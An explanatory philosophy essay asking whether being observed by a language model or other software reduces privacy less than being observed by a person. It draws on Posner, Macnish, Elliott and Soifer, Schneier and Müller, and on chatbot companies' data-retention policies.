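# Is being observed by an AI less of a privacy intrusion than being observed by a person?

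## The question and the ideas it depends on

Privacy includes such things as quiet at home and freedom from government interference in whom one marries. Information privacy is narrower and concerns what others find out about a person. For most of history, those others were human. Software now processes much of what people write, and philosophers, judges and companies disagree about whether a person loses any privacy when a program handles a message that no human ever sees.

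Take someone who writes a page about a drinking problem: how much, since when, and who does not know. Four different observers might take the page in. (An observer, here, is whatever takes in information about a person, whether a human being, an animal or a program.)

- (a) A neighbour, who knows the writer.
- (b) An employee of a distant company, whom the writer has never met.
- (c) A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produces a reply and keeps nothing.
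- (d) The same model, run by a company that keeps logs of what users type.

Someone who calls the model less of an intrusion than the neighbour could mean that the writer loses less privacy, that less harm follows, or that the experience feels less bad. The last two correspond roughly to the legal scholar Ryan Calo's 2011 distinction between "objective" and "subjective" privacy harms. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes objective harms as the unanticipated or coerced use of personal information against someone, and subjective harms as those that come from unwanted observation.

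A case can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others. Suppose the neighbour finds the page, tells nobody and behaves as before. The writer has lost privacy but has not been harmed and, if the neighbour is discreet enough, feels nothing. Or suppose nobody opens the company's logs, but a program uses them to work out a risk score and an insurer charges the writer more. The writer has clearly been harmed, but whether they have also lost privacy is disputed. Feelings are also an unreliable guide to harm and loss of privacy. Elliott and Soifer (2022) observe in *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security* that a neighbour's cat can make some people self-conscious, yet most would not think the cat as much of a threat to their privacy as its owner. A survey in which people report feeling at ease with chatbots therefore provides evidence about their feelings, but very little about harm.

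### Losing privacy, and having it violated

The philosophers Elliott and Soifer distinguish a loss of privacy from a violation of it. If the page about drinking blows out of a window and a passer-by innocently reads it, the writer has suffered a privacy loss, because the writer's life is now less private. If the neighbour goes through the writer's desk to find the page, that is a privacy violation, which is a loss that someone wrongfully causes.

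A person can also lose privacy willingly. On the access account of privacy, a person loses privacy when someone actually gains access to their personal information, so the writer who confides in a doctor gives up some privacy on purpose. Privacy is also relative to the observer. Elliott and Soifer suggest that it is more accurate to call a fact private "in regard to" a particular person than private outright, so the neighbour can know about the drinking while it remains private in regard to the writer's employer.

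The distinction between diminishing privacy and violating it is useful when the observer is software. Most people think only a moral agent can commit a violation, and it is doubtful that a chatbot is one. Register, Khan and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* by asking only what "diminishes" privacy, without presupposing any right to it. One can then ask whether a program reduces the privacy of the person writing to it before asking whether the company behind it has wronged anybody.

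Register and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of access. Anything that acquires personal information has weak access to it, as when a security camera records the writer walking into a clinic. Strong access requires a subject who perceives or understands the information, such as a guard who watches the footage. The neighbour and the employee both have strong access to the page about drinking. The two models have at least weak access, and whether a model could have strong access is an open question. If it could, it would have what Register and colleagues call direct strong access, and would reduce the writer's privacy by itself. If it could not, it might still pass the page to a person who reads it later, which they call indirect strong access. That later reading is possible with the logged model but not with the model that keeps nothing, which is why the example includes both.

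Register and colleagues are not quite consistent about whether weak access on its own reduces privacy. They first write that each kind of access diminishes privacy, in ways that matter for different values, but later write that strong access reduces privacy while weak access involves only hypothetical risks. The inconsistency is understandable, because much of the dispute about machine observers depends on this question. Other theorists define privacy by a person's control over information, or by whether the information flows as the norms of its setting require, rather than mainly by access.

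### What people want privacy for

Someone might keep a drinking problem quiet because other people might act on the information, or because they would think differently of that person whether or not they acted on it. Elliott and Soifer call the first concern a security interest (distinct from data security), meaning an interest in not being harmed through the use of information about oneself. They call the second an interest in privacy per se, meaning an interest in shaping how others perceive us, apart from anything they then do.

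The philosopher Tony Doyle imagined a "perfect voyeur" who watches someone but never uses what he sees to cause harm. Elliott and Soifer hold that the voyeur violates the victim's privacy even though the victim's security interests are intact. In the opposite case, an algorithm might use data about a person's habits to lower their credit rating, leading a bank to refuse them a loan. This damages a security interest, and it can happen without any human forming an opinion of the applicant.

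Elliott and Soifer argue that it matters what even a harmless onlooker thinks. People ordinarily know more about themselves than others do, and they use that advantage to present different sides of themselves to different people. Someone whose teetotal acquaintance happens to see them going into a liquor store loses a little control over which side the acquaintance sees, even if the acquaintance never mentions it. People can also learn about themselves from how others respond to them. Someone who tries to be witty and gets no laughs may learn that they are not very witty. Elliott and Soifer think that people come to understand themselves, and to direct their own lives, partly through such reactions.

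On this view, it matters whether the observer can connect the information with a particular person. Elliott and Soifer imagine a woman who must go out in public with only a small towel to cover her, and who might best protect her privacy by wrapping it round her head. The distant employee who reads the page about drinking with no name on it is like a passer-by who can't tell who she is, while the neighbour is like someone who would recognise her anyway.

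Calling one interest privacy "per se" and the other "security" implies that refusing someone a loan because of their private messages is, strictly speaking, a different kind of wrong from a privacy violation. Many people would readily call it a privacy problem. The distinction is useful even to someone who rejects the names, because it separates harm that requires an observer who forms opinions about the person from harm that requires only a decision about them.

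### Privacy from neighbours and privacy from companies

Observers also differ in their relationship to the person observed. Social privacy is privacy from people in one's own communities, such as family, colleagues and neighbours, while institutional privacy is privacy from companies and governments. An employee loses social privacy if his co-workers learn his sexual orientation against his wishes. If an advertising firm infers it from his browsing and uses it to choose which advertisements he sees, he loses institutional privacy, even if his co-workers don't know.

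People often keep something from those they know by disclosing it to a company instead. Someone worried about their drinking can ask a friend whether shaky hands in the morning are a bad sign, but the friend will then know, or guess, about the drinking. Typing the question into a search engine keeps it from everyone the person knows but gives a company a record of it. Someone who buys an embarrassing book online instead of paying cash at the local shop makes the same trade. Most people hardly had this option before industrialisation. They could not read, often slept in one room with the rest of the household, and had to ask somebody who knew them any question about their bodies.

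Many people now use a search engine instead of asking a friend, which is some evidence that they care more about the friend's opinion than about the company's records. This evidence is weak when they do not know what the company records. The choice also depends on what other people do. If everyone else looks such things up in private, a person who asks aloud reveals more by asking.

People make the same trade on a larger scale with a chatbot. King and colleagues point out that people may disclose far more context about themselves in a conversation than in a search query or a form, and that the back-and-forth may draw out still more, along with any documents, photographs or voice recordings they upload. The person who wrote the page about drinking might have typed only four words into a search engine, but may give a chatbot the whole page.

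### What happens to a message sent to a chatbot

The message travels from the writer's phone or computer to a company's servers. There the model processes it, usually together with the earlier part of the conversation, and generates a reply by predicting which words are likely to come next. This step doesn't require anyone to keep the text after the reply is finished. Anything else that happens to the text depends on the company and the user's settings. According to OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects the content of prompts and uploaded files, logs the user's internet address, browser, and the date and time, and monitors content for fraud and misuse. Companies do much of this monitoring with classifiers, programs that sort or score text, for instance by how likely it is to break the rules. If the user allows it, a memory feature carries details from one chat into later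 ones. OpenAI may also use chats for training, the process that adjusts a model so that later versions perform better, unless the user opts out. People sometimes read the conversations too. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to do so.

How long companies keep chats varies widely. OpenAI removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, except for legal or security reasons or when it has already separated the material from the user's account. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also has a 30-day period for deleted chats, but its help page *How long do you store my data?* gives longer periods for particular cases. If the user permits training, Anthropic may keep chats for up to five years with identifying details removed. If its automated systems flag a chat as breaking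 the rules, it keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Deleting a chat does not affect models that Anthropic has already trained on it.

Defaults matter because few people read privacy policies. King and colleagues examined the policies of six large American developers as of May 2025. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some appeared to keep the chats indefinitely. The settings have kept changing since. In November, McNeal (2026) reported in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training* that Gemini users would be able to refuse training without losing their chat history, and that Google would save chats for around two months even with history turned off.

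Commercial chatbots that keep nothing are therefore rare. ChatGPT has a temporary mode whose chats are not used for training, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to its help page *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. Some business customers have had agreements under which Anthropic stores nothing. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company stopped offering those terms for its most capable models in June 2026 and began keeping prompts and replies for 30 days to look for patterns of misuse across many requests. By default, none of its staff can read them, and any reviewer who gains access leaves an entry in a log that the reviewer cannot alter. A model that runs entirely on the writer's own computer comes closer to observer (c), but most people who confide in a chatbot are dealing with observer (d).

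### Where the dispute began

The modern argument about machine observers predates chatbots. On 16 December 2005, Risen and Lichtblau (2005) revealed in *The New York Times* that the US president had secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to eavesdrop without warrants on people inside the United States. They reported that the agency was monitoring up to 500 people there at any one time. President Bush (2005) confirmed the programme in a radio address the next day and said it intercepted the international communications of people with known links to Al Qaeda.

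Several of the programme's defenders then questioned whether screening by computer invades privacy. Within the week, the federal judge Richard Posner wrote in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (2005) that machines cannot invade privacy merely by collecting and processing data. On 30 December, Charles Fried, a Harvard law professor and former solicitor general, published *The case for surveillance* (2005) in *The Boston Globe*. He thought it likely that in the broadest stages of the scan "no human being is involved — only computers", and asked whether such impersonal screening truly violates anyone's privacy.

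Fried acknowledged that this was guesswork. He supposed that the agency constantly scanned all international electronic communications by computer, a good deal more than the president had admitted. Both he and Posner assumed that the computers would pick out some messages for closer attention, and Posner expressly defended human inspection of those. Their point about machines applied to the automated sifting beforehand and to the large number of messages that no official would ever open.

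The philosopher Vincent Müller took up the claim in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?* (2009). A telephone company's computer adds up each customer's minutes and prints a monthly bill, and it would seem silly to worry about that. Müller asked why people should worry, then, if a computer at the NSA processes the same calls.

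## The argument that only an observer who understands can reduce privacy

One answer to Müller's question is that neither the telephone company's computer nor the NSA's understands the calls it processes, and that only an observer who understands can reduce anyone's privacy. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person loses privacy only when an observer actually gains access to information about them.
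2. An observer gains access, in the relevant sense, only by grasping what the information means.
3. A machine does not grasp what the information means.
4. So a machine that takes in the information does not, by itself, reduce the person's privacy.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. It is also narrow, because "by itself" leaves out any loss of privacy that occurs when a person later reads what the machine recorded.

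In Register and colleagues' terms, the first two premises together mean that only strong access reduces privacy. Both premises are about privacy in general, so philosophers can test them with examples involving cats, gods and peeping toms as well as computers. Whether machines, and language models in particular, lack understanding is a separate dispute.

### Posner, Macnish, and Soifer and Elliott

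Posner gave the briefest version of the argument in a December 2005 op-ed. His reason was that "a computer is not a sentient being", meaning that it has no experiences. He added that sifting by computer protects privacy because it keeps most private data away from intelligence officers. In a January 2006 passage that Young (2006) quoted on her blog, he argued that a program could search people's communications without invading their privacy or breaking the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which restricts such monitoring in the United States, but that the law's limits would apply once an officer wanted to scrutinise a conversation the program had picked out.

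David Omand, a former head of GCHQ (the British counterpart of the NSA), made a related point in 2013. Open Rights Group's *Automate and chill* reports him as saying that one could almost argue that people are safer with computers, because computers are not conscious, whereas human readers might be tempted to delve. His point about temptation does not depend on any theory of privacy. Someone could agree that fewer human readers means less misuse and still think that the computer's search invades privacy.

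Posner returned to the subject in *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law* (2008), where he distinguished a "pure" interest in concealing personal information from an instrumental interest, which comes from the fear that someone will use the information against you. He imagined a woman who learns that a stranger in a remote country has seen nude photographs of her, taken secretly, and that the photographs no longer exist. Posner called this an invasion of privacy that did her no practical harm. He counted any distress she felt as a real harm, even if it had no rational basis, like nightmares after a horror film. If the stranger had blackmailed her, she would have had a different and stronger grievance.

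This is close to the distinction between privacy per se and security interests, but it fits awkwardly with Posner's remark about sentience. If the harm is distress, then a woman who is upset to learn that a computer has scanned her photographs has suffered the same kind of harm. Posner could answer that people are troubled by being seen, and that a computer sees nothing. But people may be distressed by the scanning anyway, and if they are, whether computers can invade privacy will depend on how people feel about computers.

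The philosopher Kevin Macnish bases his argument on understanding instead of sentience. In *Mass Surveillance*, Macnish (2020) defines informational privacy as a matter of whether someone who can understand private information actually accesses it, so automated systems that lack understanding cannot diminish privacy on their own. His earlier paper, *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* (2018), argues that the NSA and GCHQ significantly invaded people's privacy by collecting data in bulk if privacy is a matter of control over information, but not on the same scale if it is a matter of access. Readers who do not share the access definition have no reason yet to accept his conclusion about automated systems, so the argument needs an independent reason why understanding should matter.

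In *Nonstandard Observers and the Nature of Privacy* (2014), Soifer and Elliott noted that being watched by unusual observers has different implications for privacy from being watched by ordinary people, and looked for the characteristic that explains the difference. This led them to the interest we have in how others see us, which their 2022 article calls privacy per se.

Elliott and Soifer use the term "persona-building" for presenting different sides of oneself to different people. People can do this because they know themselves better than others know them, an advantage Elliott and Soifer call "epistemic privilege". They suspect that the underlying habit of judging one another is very old, since people who depended on a group for defence had to work out whom they could count on in a crisis.

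On this theory, understanding matters because a persona needs an audience that can form impressions. The meaning the observer attaches to what it observes must include "an element of the observer's reaction". The teetotal acquaintance outside the liquor store registers the purchase and also thinks less of the buyer. Elliott and Soifer treat this as the same thing as Macnish's semantic understanding, but a being that understood every word of a diary without reacting to any of it would satisfy Macnish's definition and might not satisfy theirs.

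Elliott and Soifer also consider the objection that a company's software may combine so many sources that its profile of someone contains more than the person knows about themselves. They accept that such systems undermine epistemic privilege and that people have little control over what the systems conclude, but they deny that this damages the interest in privacy per se. They think a profile is only distantly like one person's perception of another, partly because people rarely learn what the profile contains. Someone who is refused a bank loan, for example, may never find out what lowered their credit rating. People can try to improve a rating, for instance by putting small amounts on a card and paying them off promptly, but a bad rating would not change who they are.

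The absence of feedback is a good reason to think that profiles do not help people understand themselves as friends do, but a weaker reason to think that profiles do not reduce privacy. The perfect voyeur gives his victim no feedback either, yet Elliott and Soifer hold that he violates her privacy. Their argument depends on the claim that he forms an impression of her and the software does not, and the absence of feedback does little to support that claim.

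### Cats, voyeurs and strangers

Elliott and Soifer's main evidence that an observer must understand to reduce privacy is the neighbour's cat. The cat can see and is sentient, so sentience cannot be enough to make an observer a threat to privacy. They think the key difference between the cat and its owner is that the owner is capable of semantic understanding. But the owner can also gossip about what happened or stop inviting the person they observed to dinner, so the comparison alone does not show which of these differences makes the owner the greater threat.

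The case of the perfect voyeur helps to separate an observer's understanding from his capacity to do harm. The voyeur understands what he sees, as the owner does, but he is as harmless as the cat. If his victim still loses privacy, gossip or anything else he might do with the information cannot explain the loss. Most people think she does lose privacy, and this is the best evidence that an observer's understanding matters in its own right.

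Doyle, who devised the voyeur example, drew a different conclusion from it. In *Privacy and perfect voyeurism* (2009), he argues that there is nothing wrong with covert watching or listening that nobody ever discovers or publicises, though he acknowledges a stubborn intuition to the contrary. He thinks voyeurism that is discovered can do grave harm and deserves severe punishment. This is compatible with the argument about machines, since a person can lose privacy without anyone doing wrong. But if Doyle is right, a loss of privacy to someone who understands may not wrong anybody, so it matters less whether a machine could cause such a loss.

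Another view is that any wrong lies in how the voyeur gets his information. Persson and Savulescu (2022), in *The Impossibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, discuss a passer-by who comes across someone lying naked in the street. The first glance wrongs nobody, but continuing to stare probably wrongs the naked person, because it takes advantage of their helplessness even if the longer look reveals nothing new. In Persson and Savulescu's view, acquiring information is something that happens to people, not something they do, so nobody can have a right that others not acquire it. They would presumably say that the voyeur may be wrong to hide and watch, but not wrong to know what he learns.

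Understanding what one sees may not be enough to reduce privacy either. The passers-by who see the woman with the towel over her head understand what they are looking at, but Elliott and Soifer say that the information remains private "in a sense" because nobody can connect it with her. On their theory, an observer must understand both what the information means and whom it is about.

As a judge, Posner held in *Northwestern Memorial Hospital v. Ashcroft* (2004) that there would be an invasion of privacy even if nobody could possibly learn a patient's identity from a redacted medical record. The law professor Daniel Solove, in TeachPrivacy's *Government Surveillance Richard Posner*, found this hard to reconcile with Posner's op-ed. The two positions are consistent if a person reads the record, since Posner exempted only computers. But Posner still disagrees with Elliott and Soifer about whether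 a person invades a patient's privacy by reading a record without knowing whose it is.

Elliott and Soifer argue that anyone who obtains information from an automated system will very probably find it anonymous, which makes the system less of a threat to privacy. Their claim is more plausible for shopping statistics than for a diary. Even with the name removed, a diary page that mentions the writer's job, town and two children may identify the writer to anyone who knows the family.

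### The recording nobody plays

Suppose a machine records a conversation, nobody ever plays the recording, and its owner eventually wipes it. On the access account, the speakers have lost no privacy. Elliott and Soifer reason that if nobody opens stored information, nobody has it, so nobody can base an unwanted perception on it.

On TeachPrivacy, Solove tries to show that Posner's reasoning leads to an absurd conclusion. It would let the government install video cameras in people's homes and collect every document they ever wrote, as long as only computers gathered the results and no human saw them. Defenders of the argument have to accept that the cameras alone would not reduce anyone's privacy. They can still object that the cameras would be terrible for two reasons Solove also raises, which are that people would be afraid to speak freely and the government would gain enormous power.

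The case is also hard to imagine exactly as he describes it. Anyone who pictures a government camera in the bedroom will suspect that somebody is watching, or soon will be, and much of the horror may be a reaction to that possibility, though I doubt that all of it is.

Someone whose bathroom has a glass wall facing an empty field may say the room is not private, even on days when nobody walks past. "Private" here describes how well protected a person is, and the access account does not cover that use of the word.

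### An observer who knows everything

An all-knowing God would understand more about people than any other observer. Elliott and Soifer hold that nobody can build a persona for an audience that already knows everything, so on their theory nobody has privacy from God. In *Divine omniscience, privacy, and the state* (2017), they argue that God has an excuse and a justification for this infringement. They extend the defence to human politics as part of a theory of when infringing privacy is just.

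Persson and Savulescu use the same case to argue that there is no moral right to privacy at all. Christians believe that God is all-knowing and morally perfect. If people had a right that others not learn their secrets, God would violate it completely and so would not be perfect. Persson and Savulescu suggest that believers overlook this problem because they confuse the supposed right with moral limits on how others obtain and use information, and a perfect being would never break those limits. They accept that people have no privacy if everything about them is generally known, but deny that anyone has a right to privacy.

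In *God and the Possibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, Lundgren (2025) replies that God could diminish people's privacy without violating their rights, because a violation requires wrongdoing. God does nothing wrong if God cannot help knowing everything. If God can choose not to know something, a perfectly good God would choose not to know it whenever knowing would violate someone's right. Margaret Falls-Corbitt and Michael McLain had earlier argued that God refrains from knowing certain things out of respect for privacy. Davison (1997) criticises their view in *Privacy and Control*.

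Lundgren also suggests that privacy might exist only between people, in which case neither God nor a dog could affect it. If God's perfect understanding would make no difference, a machine's understanding might make none either, and the argument would no longer need the premise that machines fail to understand. But someone would still have to explain why the kind of observer matters so much, if not because of what it can understand or do. Lundgren presents the idea as a reasonable possibility and leaves that explanation to others.

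### Whether consequences matter more than understanding

Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) rejects the premise that only an observer who understands can reduce privacy. His *Computers vs. Humans* (2012) responds to commentators such as Heather Mac Donald of the Manhattan Institute, who had defended a proposed system for screening airline passengers by arguing that a computer "has no idea what those zeros and ones represent". Stanley agrees that an eavesdropper's intelligence affects how accurately it sorts what it hears. A crude program might label someone an anti-globalisation activist because of one phrase, without recognising that the phrase was sarcastic or that the speaker sits on the board of an international bank. But he thinks the true measure of an invasion of privacy is its real-world consequences for the person, so a program that understands less could be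 the greater threat because it makes more mistakes.

Most people would say the perfect voyeur invades his victim's privacy, even though his watching has no consequences for her. This is a problem for Stanley's view, because it means consequences cannot be the only measure of an invasion of privacy. A defender of the argument, in turn, has to explain why a program that ruins someone's life without understanding anything about them does not invade their privacy, when many people would say it does.

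The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *Surveillance by Algorithm* (2014), attacks the premise that people lose privacy only through actual access. A Google executive had compared worrying about a computer reading your email to worrying about your dog seeing you naked. Schneier replied that a dog cannot remember the details or tell anyone, and that no court order can get the information out of it. Hackers can steal a computer's records, the company can use them, and the FBI can demand them. A company may promise that its computer keeps no copy and alerts nobody, but the people it watches cannot check. For Schneier, whether or not anyone looks, "the very fact that they even could is what makes it surveillance". (His immediate target was the NSA's claim that it has not "collected" a message until somebody reads it.)

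Schneier concedes that if a computer could be isolated as completely as a dog, nobody would have any reason to worry about algorithms crawling through their data. He and Elliott and Soifer could therefore agree that a sealed machine, whose records and decisions never reached anyone, would be harmless. They disagree about how to describe the machines that people actually encounter, which are connected to companies and governments. Theorists who define privacy as control over information could find a loss of privacy even with the sealed machine, if its owner had taken the data without permission.

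Other critics think that focusing on the computer lets the people behind it escape blame. Healy (2005), in *Posner forgets himself*, agreed with Posner that computers are not sentient and can't do anything by themselves, and said that this was the problem, since people decide what the computers look for and organisations use them. The Nation's *Computer Programs Are People, Too* calls the appeal to unthinking programs the "Google defense", and argues that companies and governments use it to shield themselves from blame for what they do. These objections are strong against anyone who infers that an organisation has done nothing wrong because only its computer looked, but weaker against the argument itself, which is about what a person has lost rather than who is to blame.

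Defenders reply that a risk of losing privacy is not yet a loss of privacy. Elliott and Soifer accept that stored information creates a risk as long as someone might read it. They say that people who worry about their privacy when a machine gathers data are largely mistaken, but that the gathering can still seriously damage those people's security interests. In one of their examples, taken from Macnish, a robot gathers evidence that someone has broken a law and is programmed to start legal action. That person could face a court case before any human had formed an opinion of them.

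The reply is fair, but it can make the risk sound less serious than it is. A driver who runs a red light does something wrong even if the road is empty, and a company that guards people's diaries poorly may wrong the writers before anyone reads them. Still, distinguishing the two dangers is useful because they call for different remedies. A company can reduce the chance that people will read its records by deleting them, encrypting them or restricting staff access. Restricting staff access doesn't protect the person whom the robot takes to court, who needs rules about what the robot may do.

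### If machines do not understand

Suppose the first two premises survive these objections and machines do not understand what they process. The person who wrote the page about drinking then loses no privacy to a model that keeps nothing. With the model whose company keeps logs, the writer loses privacy only when somebody reads the log, which could happen years later without the writer ever finding out. If a program scanned a million people's messages and officers read those of a hundred, the hundred would have lost privacy and the rest would only have been at risk of losing it.

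A person can also learn something private from a machine without reading the original text. If a program reports that a named customer probably has a drinking problem, the employee who sees the report has learned and understood something about that customer. The argument therefore covers less automated sifting than it first appears to, because organisations usually sift messages to tell somebody the result.

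The argument also does not establish that anyone may collect the data. Posner thought the government was entitled to it for the limited purpose of protecting national security. Macnish agrees with him that automated processing does not in itself involve a significant loss of privacy, but still calls mass surveillance "deeply problematic".

Elliott and Soifer judged in April 2022 that AI systems were more like the cat than its owner. They were writing about systems that profile people largely without their knowledge and rarely show them the results. After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, people could tell a machine about themselves and get an answer.

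## Whether a language model counts as such an observer

Müller thought that data mining, the automated search for patterns in large stores of data, breaches people's privacy whether or not machines understand what they process. He presented the argument as a dilemma:

1. Programs systematically mine people's data.
2. A machine that analyses data either understands the data or does not.
3. If it understands the data, it breaches privacy.
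4. If it does not, a human being has to complete the analysis, and this breaches privacy.
5. So data mining breaches privacy.

Müller used "breach" to mean something that legal authorisation can justify, so a breach in his sense is closer to a privacy loss than to a privacy violation. He supported the first premise with a survey of American surveillance programmes. One of them, Total Information Awareness, would have combined bank, tax, medical, telephone and travel records so that officials could "read everything without reading everything". He took the second premise for granted, though he allowed for a possible grey zone between understanding and not understanding.

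The third premise requires that understanding information be sufficient to breach privacy, even when whatever understands it is not a person. Müller argued that privacy concerns access by other persons, and that nobody's privacy is violated unless someone understands the information. This makes understanding necessary for a breach, but doesn't show that it is sufficient. Someone who thinks only people can intrude on privacy could accept that a machine understands everything it reads and still reject the premise.

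The fourth premise depended on what machines could do in 2007, when Müller finished the paper. He had good reason to doubt that statistics could tell a terrorist from a philosopher who writes about privacy. An American terrorism database then held 325,000 names, which officials said belonged to a little over 200,000 people, given aliases and variant spellings. About 32,000 of them were coded "armed and dangerous" but also had the lowest handling code, so the FBI would not be told if anyone came across them. A person had to go through results like these before they were of any use.

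A current language model can read the philosopher's whole correspondence, work out that the word "bomb" comes from a seminar paper, and write down its reasons. If its operator has connected it to the right software, it can also close the philosopher's account. It will make mistakes, as human analysts do, but it can do all of this without a person's help. Even much simpler software can act alone. In The Nation, the philosopher Samir Chopra describes a risk program that blocks a customer's credit card and emails a warning without involving anyone at the card company.

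Müller's dilemma therefore no longer shows that privacy suffers whether or not models understand what they read. If they don't, they can still complete the analysis, and by Müller's own standard there need be no breach. If they do, the conclusion depends entirely on the third premise. Müller had hoped to avoid deciding whether machines understand, but he no longer can.

### Understanding

Register and colleagues distinguish two senses of the word "aware". Someone who is aware that it is Tuesday knows a fact, while someone who is aware of their surroundings is having an experience. Register and colleagues think it plausible that at least one of these, understanding or conscious experience, is enough to give an observer strong access.

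The case for understanding is that people care about how others interpret them, and interpreting a person is plausibly the same as understanding information about them. Register and colleagues think that, if this is right, AI agents may be capable of strong access relatively soon, even if none of them is conscious.

Whether today's models already qualify depends on what understanding is. If it is an ability, they have a lot of it. Given the page about drinking, a good model can point out that the writer seems to be hiding the problem from a sister, say which sentence suggests this, and explain why stopping suddenly could be dangerous. A person who could do all that would have understood the page. Chopra uses a similar test, in which a program knows something if it can use the information, just as a person shows they know a safe's combination by opening it.

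The philosopher John Searle rejected such tests. In his 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering Chinese messages. His answers make sense to the people outside, but he doesn't know what they mean. Müller cites Searle for the view that no computer understands anything merely by being a computer. The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues think that people who read a language model's output supply the meaning themselves, because they habitually treat fluent text as something that somebody meant (Mooradian, 2024, *Conversational Agents and Personal Privacy Harms Case Study*).

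Better performance does not answer Searle, since the man in his room could have an excellent rulebook and still not understand the answers he gives. But if Searle is right, the difference between the model and an understanding neighbour may never show up in anything the model writes or does. The difference might still matter to the writer, because most people think the victim of a perfect voyeur loses privacy even though she never notices any difference.

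If understanding is an ability and is enough for strong access, then observer (c), the model that keeps nothing, reduces the writer's privacy at least while it composes the reply. It doesn't reduce the writer's privacy if Searle is right and strong access requires understanding.

### Consciousness

The other candidate is conscious experience. Register and colleagues propose it because an observer's learning something is arguably good or bad only if the observer is conscious. That reason would make consciousness necessary for the kind of access that matters, but they claim it is sufficient. This is harder to believe, since the neighbour's cat is presumably conscious. A more defensible version would require both consciousness and understanding, so a model that understood the whole page but experienced nothing would not reduce the writer's privacy.

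Experts disagree sharply about whether AI systems are conscious or soon will be. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that they already were, while the neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks AI consciousness is far off, if it is possible at all. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, argues that nobody knows who is right, and that nobody will know before companies have built thousands or millions of systems whose consciousness is in dispute.

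Companies disagree too. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to think and behave, calls questions about Claude's consciousness "deeply uncertain". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, quotes that passage as a warning. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) writes that AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer" and that training them to think they might will make them harder to control. According to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the philosopher Thomas Nagel was just as dismissive in November, and other philosophers disagreed about whether such certainty was justified.

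Most of the evidence is indirect, because a model trained on human writing would probably talk about feelings whether it had any or not. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) combined a range of theories and found evidence against 2024 language models being conscious. That evidence was not decisive, and it was much weaker than the evidence against simpler AI systems. Estimates depend heavily on the weight given to each theory. In *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a reading of the evidence favourable to language models gives a 79% probability that they are conscious, but the same reading gives about 10% when most of the weight goes to theories that require a closer physical resemblance to living things.

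The last large survey to ask philosophers whether the AI systems of the time were conscious was in 2020, before ChatGPT. About 82% rejected or leaned against the view that they were, and about 3% accepted or leaned towards it, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026).

Someone who thinks that privacy depends on a conscious observer should therefore consider it unlikely but possible that a chatbot reduces privacy by itself. Being wrong about this would be serious. Register and colleagues warn that if aware agents were everywhere, people might hardly ever be alone.

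### Whether a model forms a view of anybody

Elliott and Soifer's theory requires an observer to form an impression of the person, which takes more than understanding. Whether AI does this depends a lot on which part of the system one looks at.

One program might store a profile of the writer as a database row containing their age, postcode and the entry "alcohol 0.83". Another compares the number with a threshold to decide which advertisements to show. Neither program has to connect the number with drinking or with a human life, so it would be an exaggeration to call the profile a view of the writer. Register and colleagues largely agree with Elliott and Soifer that systems that do not interact with people do little damage to self-presentation, but they expect more damage from agents that talk like humans.

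Between chats, a summary in a chatbot's memory is no more an opinion about the writer than a doctor's notes are when locked in a cabinet, even though it looks more like a thought: "Drinks most evenings since the divorce. Hasn't told sister. Worried about shaking hands." The summary's importance depends on what the model does with it when the writer comes back.

A judgement comes closest to an impression. If the model tells the writer, "I think you're playing this down," the remark evaluates a particular person on the basis of evidence, and the model might withdraw it if the writer supplied more. The remark also gives the writer a response to learn from, which Elliott and Soifer say people rarely get from a credit rating. A writer who had honestly believed that the drinking was under control might reconsider.

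The model's judgement may be shallow. If someone instructed the model to be encouraging, it might read the same page and only praise the writer's honesty. In a new chat without memory, it would start with no opinion of the writer. The neighbour cannot change their mind on command, and will still hold their opinion when they next meet the writer. Memory makes the model more like the neighbour, because a harsh judgement saved in a summary could affect its replies for months, including replies about work or holidays. The writer may be able to delete the saved judgement, however.

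### An adviser that can tell nobody

Mooradian's example of a fictional adviser, iSoph, separates a model's access to personal information from the risk that it will pass that information on. iSoph runs on its own computer. It reads everything its user browses, writes and stores, watches the user through cameras, and infers things that the user does not know. It speaks like a person and can start conversations. It can download updates but cannot send anything out, so nobody else, including its maker, can get the data, and the user is completely sure of this.

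These conditions rule out most privacy harms, such as identity theft, but Mooradian thinks that some remain. He imagines iSoph telling the user that they have spent a lot of time on social media, giving the total in hours and minutes, and recommending articles to balance their political views. The user might welcome one such remark, but after weeks of them might feel constantly watched and judged, and begin to avoid doing certain things at home.

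iSoph is not a person, as Mooradian accepts, and the user knows it. But he argues that people respond to speech largely without thinking, so a user can "half-believe" that someone is there. His remedy is to make iSoph behave more like a search engine. It would wait for questions, present its answers as structured information and, if it spoke at all, sound deliberately unlike a person in conversation.

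Little of the harm depends on what iSoph knows, because the redesigned version could collect the same data and draw the same conclusions without making the user feel watched. Mooradian has therefore described a subjective harm, in Calo's sense, but it is not clear that he has described a loss of privacy. If iSoph understands and experiences nothing, using it comes close to what Register and colleagues call "accessless" care, in which people can talk about their problems without any observer having strong access. Register and colleagues think such care could help people who are too afraid of being judged to see a human therapist.

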